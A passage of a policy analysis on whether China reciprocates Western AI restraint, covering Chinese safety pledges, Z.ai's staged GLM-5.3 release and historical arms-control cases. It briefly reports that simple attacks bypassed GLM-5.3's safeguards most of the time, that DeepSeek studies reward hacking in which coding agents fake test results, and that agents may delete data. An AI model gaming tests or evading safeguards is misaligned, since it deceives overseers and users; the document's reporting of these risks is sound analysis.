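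This is a case of foreign influence, and an open statement was part of it. But the influence seems to have worked because it included Chinese scientists and offered their government a model it could copy with little effort, with a seat at international meetings as the reward. It did not require any Western laboratory to slow down, and none in China did so afterwards.

### What leaders' statements are worth

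Chinese leaders talked about control of AI well before foreigners began asking for a slowdown. In 2018 Xi said that China must ensure AI is "safe, reliable, and controllable". In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, an expert body chaired by Xue Lan under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Xi repeated this principle at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, when he said that AI should always remain under human control.

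The Party made more specific commitments later. In July 2024 its Central Committee promised a system for supervising AI safety, without specifying which risks. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The official report of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced that session.

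Its timing does not suggest that Beijing was copying Washington, because President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI three months earlier. DeepSeek's success may be a better explanation, since it made it more likely that a serious accident would happen first in a Chinese laboratory.

Statements like these have some practical effect. TC260's principle on preventing loss of control in 3.0 repeats the Politburo's list of monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word, and ends with the aim of human control that Xi set out in July. The wording on this point can be traced to Chinese leaders rather than to any Western letter.

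MIRI reads such statements, including Xi's and one by Premier Li Qiang in June 2026, as signs that China is willing to coordinate with other countries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that China would keep robust commitments. They could both be right, because a government can sincerely want an agreement and still break it when a rival seems to be gaining. Xi's words are decent evidence of whether China wants an agreement but almost no help in predicting whether it would keep one, which depends on whether outsiders could detect a violation and what consequences Beijing would face.

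MIRI's reading also has a weakness, because "control" means something broader to the Party than to a researcher worried about runaway models. Sheehan and Singer note that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. Beijing could pursue control in this broader sense alone, through censorship rules and security checks, without an agreement with other countries.

### Guidance, binding duties and the missing AI law

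The framework is only guidance, but it may lead to binding standards and rules. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and expect China to turn its version into standards much faster. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second edition, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. By October 2025, the finished standards included ones for labelling AI-generated content, a much easier subject than loss of control.

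In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Standard. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The regulators have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the first in the world according to Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI. The May policy came before both the July employees' letter and Amodei's essay on pacing, so neither can have caused it.

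The main binding duties come from the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which requires companies to register and test their models before offering them to the public. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes tests made up of thousands of questions on subjects from subversion of the state to age discrimination. A model must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". Some companies gave up on generative AI after seeing the requirements and turned to industrial uses.

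Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. But Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these duties apply because a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. TC260 advises developers to check safety during training, but no outside evaluator has a legal right to stay in a laboratory while that happens.

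This leaves a gap in the very area that concerns the preface to 3.0. The 2023 rules would seem not to apply to a company that used an unreleased model to help build the next one, because it would not be offering a service to the public. China could therefore strictly enforce every binding duty in those rules without slowing recursive self-improvement.

A comprehensive AI law might close the gap, but China doesn't have one yet. In June 2023 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, said it would begin preparing a draft that year for the national legislature, and scholars expected the law to combine the separate regulations. The government then put the law off. In June 2026 Sheehan wrote that China had opted for a series of narrow regulations instead of a comprehensive law like the European Union's. Officials call this approach "small, fast, flexible". It lets the government correct its rules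 as the technology changes, and it also avoids a general debate about how powerful a model should be allowed to become.

### Confidence, growth and a Western slowdown

The delay to the law fits the cycle of loosening and tightening that Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment see in Chinese AI policy. On their account foreign ideas matter less than Beijing's confidence in its own technology and the state of its economy. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

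| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China sees itself as catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | 2.3% growth in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes, and a crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules on generative AI, and a delay to the AI law |
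| Since early 2025 | High after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Rapid adoption of AI, with more control over content, data and staff |

In the first period, the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy and the internet regulators had a marginal role. China's share of global AI start-up funding rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the global facial recognition market, and many in the Party thought the country had largely caught up. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) then took the lead with its rules on algorithms and deepfakes, while other regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and halted the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group.

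ChatGPT ended that confidence, just as growth slowed sharply and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. The CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI under these conditions. The scholar Zhang Linghan titled her analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles. The NDRC, which is responsible for the economy, signed the final version second, after the CAC.

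The cycle explains the strictness of Chinese rules better than their content. Sheehan considers the generative AI regulation by far China's most important AI rule, yet it dates from the period when leaders felt weakest. The arrival of chatbots prompted the rule, and China's weakness made it milder. The evidence for the cycle is also thin, since four periods contain only three turning points. The crackdown that began in 2020 hit private tutoring as hard as technology, so confidence in AI can't have been its only cause.

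Singer and Sheehan's argument leads to two opposite predictions about a Western slowdown. If American laboratories slowed and Chinese models caught up, China's leaders might feel secure enough to regulate more, as they did in 2020. But China's economy is weak and its leaders count on AI for growth, so they might instead treat an American pause as a chance to win customers. Leaders' confidence and the state of the economy favored the same policy in earlier periods but have favored different ones since 2025, so Singer and Sheehan expect Beijing's next moves to be harder to predict than ever.

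It is unclear whether Chinese confidence was rising or falling in 2026. In June, Sheehan thought American companies had regained some of their advantage over the past year, thanks to more money and computing power. In September, *Global Times* cited an index that showed only a small gap. The cycle depends on how large Chinese leaders believe the gap is, which outsiders can only guess from the leaders' actions.

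DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the closest thing to a test of how China would respond to an American slowdown, because it also suddenly improved China's position relative to the United States. Xi and Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's chief executive, and state companies and local governments, many of them heavily indebted, rushed to use its models. Within months, regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content and planned digital identity checks, and the authorities tightened control over DeepSeek's staff and investors.

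Both predictions were partly right. Beijing imposed more control and pushed for faster adoption, but it set no limit on model size or capability. An American slowdown might produce the same mix of responses. However, R1 was a Chinese achievement, and leaders proud of their own company's success might react quite differently to a rival that chooses to slow down, especially if they suspect a trick.

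## Whether Chinese developers adopt and keep safety pledges

### The Seoul commitments

China's binding rules largely leave developers to decide how to test an unreleased model and when to stop work on a dangerous one, and some developers have made promises about those decisions. The commitments from the May 2024 Seoul AI summit are the clearest test of how Chinese developers treat a pledge that began abroad, because Chinese and Western companies signed the same text.

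Three of the twenty signatories are Chinese. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, signed at the summit, and the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by early 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* sets out the main promises:

- to assess the risks of frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
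- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- to explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold;
- in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The signatories also promised to publish a frontier safety framework, in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one when the paper appeared in June 2026, and neither had five of the other seventeen. The Chinese companies' record is worse, but three companies are too few to show that being Chinese was the reason.

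Meanwhile, the practice spread elsewhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Z.ai had an obvious opportunity to adopt one in August 2026, when it released a model with strong hacking skills. But its model card, *GLM-5.3*, contains only capability scores, with no danger thresholds or safety test results.

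The most demanding of the Seoul promises has lost support in the West too. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems, in which one company gains little by stopping if its competitors carry on. Any Chinese company considering such a promise could see that Anthropic was no longer willing to make it alone.

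### Pledges made in China

On 24 December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, launched its own AI Safety Commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counts seventeen signatories, though some accounts count sixteen and date the commitments to early 2025. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text signed, as did companies that had not signed the Seoul text, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei.

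The companies promised to fund safety teams, to test their models by attacking them, and to protect their data, software and hardware. They also promised more openness to outside oversight and more research on the safety of advanced systems, especially agents and robots. Most of these promises would be familiar to Western developers.

A second Chinese text is much closer to the Western frameworks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The recommended tests for this include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two benchmarks from American researchers.

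| | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Twenty companies from several countries | Seventeen Chinese companies at first | Nobody is bound; it is an example for developers |
| Testing | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Before release and throughout the model's life | Forecasts before development, tests before release, monitoring afterwards |
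| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | Little emphasis | Yellow and red lines |
| Response to a severe risk | No development or release if the company can't reduce the risk | "Timely measures for remediation" | Possible limits on development or release |

The alliance's commitments therefore lack the one part of the Seoul text that could stop a project. The Shanghai framework includes it, but the big commercial developers do not have to follow that example. More Chinese companies signed the domestic pledge than the foreign one, which may be because of who asked them to sign, or only because the domestic pledge demanded less.

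Western influence on the alliance's pledge is unusually easy to document. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that works closely with the alliance, asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, including details of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. Concordia AI reports that CAICT also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

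These were working documents that another company could adapt. CAICT used them to ask Chinese companies about testing, not to ask them to slow down.

The China AI Safety and Development Association oversaw an update to the commitments in July 2025. Five more companies signed, and the new text calls for signatories to pay closer attention to how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* interprets this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, though the phrase is vague.

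It is hard to tell how well the signatories have kept their pledges. In a Concordia AI survey that the paper cites, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Others may test without publishing. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. Private tests can still make a model safer, but they do nothing to convince foreign competitors that DeepSeek is being careful, and those competitors would need to believe this before deciding to slow down.

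### How American companies kept their promises

American companies also have a patchy record with voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from leading AI companies on subjects such as testing, sharing information and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024 were keeping their promises.

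They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator that its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven scoring zero. Some of those eleven barely develop models, so the pledge hardly applied to them. Others may have had good reasons not to describe their defences in public. Companies get no credit under this method for work they don't disclose, so DeepSeek's unpublished tests would also score zero.

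The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety information, took the top six places with at least 60 per cent each. Membership may have made them more careful, or they may already have been careful when they joined. Wang and colleagues also criticise the White House for not creating a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. CAICT did set its signatories a deadline to report to it, but did not require them to publish the information.

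No comparable scorecard seems to exist for the Chinese pledge, so nobody can say whether its signatories would do better or worse than 53 per cent. American and Chinese developers differ most clearly in what they publish. Most of the leading American developers have a public framework that outsiders can hold them to, even if they later weaken it, while the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments have published no framework that outsiders could check.

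### Z.ai holds back a model for two weeks

Z.ai has broken its promise to publish a framework, but when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because of the model's hacking skills, a step the Seoul text was meant to encourage. The company wrote that it was "taking a staged approach to release," as quoted in a Wired article reposted by traeai. Selected security partners would test the model in controlled settings first, and everyone else would get it two weeks later. The weights appeared on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

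Z.ai says in the *GLM-5.3* model card that the model's cyber skills "developed faster than we expected". By the company's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. The same figures put Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above 76 on that test, but GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of both on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws.

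GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the stage in which developers train a finished base model to do particular tasks better. A country could therefore delay every large pre-training run, and its existing models could still become much better at hacking within a few months.

Before releasing the model's weights, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. They quote an outside view that risk management for open-weight models in China is becoming "more sophisticated". Critics told them that such safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model.

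Tests by Anthropic support the critics. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated attacks. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on Chinese AI, so an independent replication would be valuable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also ranked the model first among open-weight models for cyber skills.

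The two weeks were useful mainly as a head start for defenders. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The projects' maintainers had a little time to fix some of them before anyone could download the model. Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Mythos, and its partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

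The licence also became stricter. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the permissive MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. The GLM-5.3 licence requires some companies that host the model for others and exceed a revenue threshold to pass a security review by Z.ai first. This may keep the model away from careless hosts, but it would not cover a small criminal group, which would never reach the threshold. The review also gives Z.ai a say in whether its largest commercial rivals can host the model.

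### Why Z.ai waited

Z.ai attributed the delay to the model's test results, which may be enough to explain it. But the company was also under pressure from its own government. In July the Commerce Ministry called in Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release, according to an article republished by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The meeting gave Z.ai good reason to show that it could manage a risky release by itself.

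The day before Z.ai's announcement, Cheung and Wang (2026) predicted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that developers would remain free to publish models with basic capabilities, while frontier models would face a security review and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Z.ai's partner testing looks rather like a voluntary version of that review.

Recent accidents may have added to the caution. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the release followed a string of incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which Z.ai knew well because its GLM-5.2 model had helped in the investigation.

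Foreign examples probably influenced how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more than its decision to be careful. The early access for trusted defenders resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Z.ai knew about that approach, since it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. So it seems to have borrowed the idea of early access for defenders while attacking Anthropic for keeping access restricted. But Z.ai may simply have followed security researchers' long-standing custom of giving software makers time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

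The calls for a slowdown are a less likely cause. The American employees' July letter was about the pace of development, but Z.ai delayed only publication and kept improving the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) concluded from the launch that Chinese laboratories were "forging ahead" with better cyber skills while some American ones slowed their releases over security risks.

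### Safety work at other developers

In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot was also curbing offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. CAISI had found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in its tests of cyber skill, and the model's release had alarmed American policymakers. Chinese regulators were discussing limits on exports at the same time. Moonshot may have been responding to any of these pressures, or simply to the risk that a customer would use Kimi for a crime.

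ByteDance's new safety department looks less impressive than its rank in the company suggests. ByteDance created it in August 2026 as a top-level unit, at the same level as Seed, its AI research arm, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the unit reportedly grew out of a data team from 2023, and its listed work consists of finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. ByteDance signed the alliance's commitments, which include a promise to fund dedicated safety teams, so it could present the department as keeping that promise, and a count of safety teams based on press reports would probably include it.

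DeepSeek has published work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. Developers have reason to care about this even without foreign warnings, because a coding agent that fakes its test results is a bad product. When Z.ai tested GLM-5.3's hacking skills, it let the model reach only a short list of approved websites, and said this was to stop it cheating. The restriction also makes it harder for a model to attack outside systems, so ordinary engineering may produce some safety measures without anyone campaigning for them.

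Domestic regulators reacted quickly when Chinese companies and local governments began using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026. They were responding to a practical problem, and no foreign appeal was involved. Central authorities restricted the agent's use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's computer emergency response team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data. The AI Industry Alliance, which had organised the safety commitments, then told organisations to monitor agents for abnormal behaviour and shut them down when they found it.

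Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitor that could show whether such efforts make models safer. It tests American and Chinese models for four kinds of risk and combines the results into a Risk Index. The highest values on record rose over the year before the first report, as *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes:

| Risk | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
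| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

The GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk scores despite being among the most capable, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as dangerous skills. Cyber risk in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell. That is a good sign for three developers that rarely explain their safety work in public, although the index doesn't show why their models improved.

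In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, so part of the increase may come from changes to the tests.

If misuse safeguards are improving faster, Chinese regulation may be one reason. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the Shanghai AI conference in July, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Their regulators were concentrating on political content and information security. A laboratory that works this way will improve what the regulator checks, and in 2026 few binding rules required anyone to check for loss of control.

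### Foreign bans, tests and customers

Foreign governments can also put pressure on Chinese developers by limiting their sales. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and in February the app disappeared from South Korean app stores after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns. It returned to the South Korean stores in April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

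The South Korean case is a clear example of a Chinese developer changing its conduct in response to foreign pressure. The regulator's demands were specific and easy to meet, and DeepSeek regained access to the market in return. But the case concerned personal data. Slowing down AI development would be a much larger sacrifice, and those who call for it usually offer no reward.

Foreign government tests of Chinese models put pressure on companies' reputations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and judged its safeguards and security "mixed". Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with several new layers of protection. The timing is consistent with a response to criticism, but Z.ai also had to consider its own alarming test results and the Commerce Ministry.

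A test that shows a model is highly capable can work against restraint by giving its developer good publicity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Z.ai such a result when it found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. Users had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in a month, by one count on its model card, so doubts about its safeguards evidently hadn't deterred them.

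Investors don't seem to have demanded much either. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which obliged them to disclose serious business risks to investors. By the June count, neither had published the framework it promised at Seoul.

American restrictions have sometimes pushed Z.ai towards more openness. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), published by The Context, a little-known site whose account deserves some caution. A day later Z.ai promised "radical openness" and said that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few who could take it away at any moment. This would have appealed to foreign customers who had just lost access to an American model.

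Chinese laboratories also blame American chip controls for weak testing. Several people told the Asia Society analysts that limited computing power leaves less for safety evaluations. The complaint is self-serving, and laboratories choose how to divide the chips they have. But thorough testing takes a lot of computing power, and a company struggling to keep up will be tempted to use it for training instead.

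The prospect of selling abroad gives Z.ai and its competitors a reason to look safe, but they have little reason to pay for safety measures if they expect to lose those customers whatever they do. Their access to foreign markets has become less certain. In August 2026 the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between the American and Chinese sides in AI, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* described Chinese developers as having less room to operate, with Washington likely to restrict their models and Beijing considering limits on what they could send abroad.

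## How China responded to earlier foreign restraint in weapons and biology

AI companies have made safety pledges only since 2023, too recently to show whether China follows foreign restraint after a long delay. In five cases involving older technologies with longer records, foreign governments or scientists accepted or called for a limit, and Beijing then had to decide whether to adopt it. China waited fifteen years in one case and about two in another, and it rejected a third limit outright.

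### Biological weapons: joining after fifteen years

In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons for the United States. He could do this because the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI developer that slows down has no comparable technology to rely on instead.

Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons and opened for signature in April 1972. The People's Republic of China did not help draft the text. It took over China's seat at the United Nations only in October 1971, when negotiators had almost finished. In 1972 its representative called the convention a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

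China joined the Biological Weapons Convention on 15 November 1984. In its statement on joining, published in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Fourth Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, etc. for 1984* (1985), China complained that the convention did not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, had no effective means of verification and lacked strong sanctions. All of this had been just as true in 1972, so the change was in China, which under Deng Xiaoping was opening its economy and joining organisations it had once shunned, including the International Atomic Energy Agency earlier that year. Nixon's example was at best a remote cause, in that it helped to create a treaty that China later joined for its own reasons.

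It is also unclear whether joining changed anything inside Chinese laboratories. China said in 1984 that it had never produced or possessed biological weapons, but the US State Department reported in 2022 that China had continued offensive work until 1987, three years after joining, according to The Washington Times (2022). The department's earlier accusations were different. In 2005 it believed that China still kept some elements of an offensive programme, according to NTI's *China Biological Overview*. By 2010 it had dropped that claim and complained instead that China had documented neither its old programme nor the programme's destruction (quoted in NTI (2021)). Outsiders can't check the intelligence behind any of these findings.

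The convention does little to settle such disputes. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* explains that a member can complain to the UN Security Council, but that no investigation has ever followed and China could veto one. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Because nobody can check whether members comply, a rival's signature is poor evidence that it has stopped developing biological weapons.

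### Nuclear tests: stopping when the warhead was ready

The Soviet Union announced a moratorium on nuclear tests in October 1991. France followed in April 1992 and the United States in October 1992. China conducted seven more tests before it stopped in July 1996.

China was fairly open about its nuclear testing. On 5 October 1993, the day of one of these tests, it promised to help conclude a test-ban treaty "no later than 1996", according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, the summary of a Stanford University report. A year later, a senior official told Western reporters that China needed "a few more" tests so that nobody would try to blackmail it (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

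China also had a technical reason for testing. Its existing warheads were too large and heavy for the road-mobile missile it wanted, and its designers needed the tests to perfect a smaller warhead, according to Kulacki's *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (2025). The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) likewise describes the last tests as an effort to develop smaller, more potent warheads while China still could.

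Chinese weapons scientists had expected a test ban ten years earlier. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015) uses their memoirs and biographies to reconstruct the history of the Chinese neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill with radiation rather than blast. In July 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared an earlier moratorium on nuclear tests and challenged the United States to sign a ban. In 1986, the physicist Deng Jiaxian, who was dying of cancer, called two colleagues to his hospital bed to write to the Party's Central Committee. They warned that the other nuclear powers might soon have no further need for tests and agree to prohibit them, so China should speed up its own. The Central Committee approved and provided the money.

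This episode is the most worrying one for those who advocate showing restraint first. The scientists knew of Gorbachev's gesture, and the prospect of a ban gave them an argument for testing sooner.

China's 30-month gap in nuclear testing around the time of the Soviet moratorium was not a response to it. China's last test before the gap was in December 1984, seven months before Gorbachev announced the moratorium. Ray points to domestic changes in 1985 that help explain why the gap lasted so long. Deng Xiaoping expected 10 to 15 years of peace and was moving money to civilian projects, and the general who had championed the neutron bomb retired.

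Foreign moratoria on nuclear testing in the 1990s did not obviously speed up or slow China's own testing. China conducted 11 tests from 1990 to 1996, or about 1.6 a year, compared with roughly 1.4 over the whole programme. A report for the US Congress, *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (1997), also found that China had tested at a stable rate.

China's position in the treaty talks did change. In June 1996 it dropped its demand for an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. It also agreed to stop testing when the treaty was signed instead of waiting for ratification, The Independent reported at the time. China conducted its last declared test on 29 July and began a moratorium the next day, almost four years after the United States began its own. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September.

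The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) presented China's moratorium on nuclear testing as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. It did not mention the moratoria of the other nuclear powers. It also said that China now had "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force", which fits the timing much better than the appeals do, since those had been made for years.

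Self-interest doesn't fully explain why China stopped testing, though. China would have learned more from further tests, and it disliked parts of the treaty, especially the rules on inspections. CISAC adds that Beijing wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth and did not want to stand apart from a worldwide trend. The other powers' moratoria helped create that trend. If the United States had kept testing, there would probably have been no treaty in 1996 and no deadline for China to meet. Foreign restraint may well have been necessary for China to stop, even though China took years to do so and first finished the tests it needed.

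The United States had little to lose by waiting. It had conducted 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715, against 45 for China by Kulacki's count. Designers learn less from each additional test, so the two superpowers gave up little by stopping. In 2002, Kulacki heard a Chinese weapons scientist argue that the superpowers had wanted the test ban to lock in their lead. *Global Times* made much the same charge against Amodei in 2026. China signed the test ban despite that suspicion, so an angry reaction to a proposal doesn't rule out a later agreement.

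### What China kept, and what others can check

China stopped testing nuclear weapons but later expanded its arsenal, from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 in 2025, according to American estimates cited in *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao argues that China kept its arsenal small for decades mainly because it was poor. Mao saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures." As China grew richer, it adopted more of the nuclear practices it had once criticised in others.

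China showed a more limited kind of restraint with the neutron bomb. The United States and France gave up their neutron bombs, and by 1986 there was a strong international taboo against the weapon. China still tested one successfully in 1988, but apparently never deployed it. Liu Huaqiu, a specialist who had worked on the tests, argued that China did not need the weapon but should master it as a "technology reserve". According to Ray, Soviet alarm about the bomb had made it more attractive to Chinese leaders. The equivalent in AI would be for China to build a dangerous model but keep it from the public, which would reduce some risks of misuse but would not slow development.

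Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than biological weapons work, but China's record on them is also disputed. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, according to Alam and Singh (2026). He said it had used decoupling, a method of muffling an explosion. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* gives an estimated yield equal to about five tons of conventional explosive, compared with 1,000 to 5,000 tons for China's last declared test. China denies the accusation, and outside experts have said that such a small event is hard to assess. In July 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that China had honoured its testing moratorium for 30 years.

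So other countries can be fairly confident that China has stopped the large tests it would most need for new warhead designs, but they can't be sure about very small ones.

### Anti-satellite missiles: the same conduct without the promise

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth to hit a satellite. Such tests leave debris that endangers other spacecraft. On 7 December the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on all countries to make the same promise. China voted against the resolution, which passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

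*Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) draws on official statements and interviews with diplomats, including one from China. By October 2023, 37 countries had promised not to conduct destructive tests of these missiles. The United States was among them, but China, Russia and India, the only other countries that had destroyed a satellite with such a missile, were not.

Chinese officials had several objections:

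- They called the American initiative "a cheat move" that sought military advantage under the pretext of arms control. The United States had already tested its own weapon.
- The resolution covered only tests. It left countries free to develop, build, deploy and use the missiles.
- China disliked the division of countries into responsible and irresponsible ones, and thought that law should decide what was acceptable.

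The Chinese diplomat whom Sooi interviewed was more candid. The diplomat said that a country that already has the weapon has no technical reason to test it again, and that international pressure and legal liability discourage another test. But a test could still signal resolve if the country's security were under severe threat, so China wanted to keep the option. The diplomat insisted that opposing the resolution did not mean China was planning a test, and added that, "considering the general state of geopolitics," it was very hard for China to support an American initiative or for the United States to support a Chinese one.

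One interview can't establish why Beijing voted as it did, but the answer is consistent with China's conduct. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007 and is not known to have done so again. By the time the Americans proposed ending such tests, China had in practice refrained from them for fifteen years. Its vote was a refusal, although its test record might look like matching. China was not reciprocating, because its restraint came before the American proposal.

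This case also weakens the idea that China agrees to a limit once it has finished its own work. China had already demonstrated the weapon, the limit was easy to verify, and China would have given up little by agreeing. It still voted no, mainly, it seems, because the proposal was American and called for a political promise, while China and Russia had long wanted a treaty against weapons in space.

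### Gene-edited babies: a scandal at home

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced in Hong Kong the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, an international summit in Washington had declared such births irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. The Chinese Academy of Sciences co-organised the summit, so leading Chinese scientists had helped set this limit.

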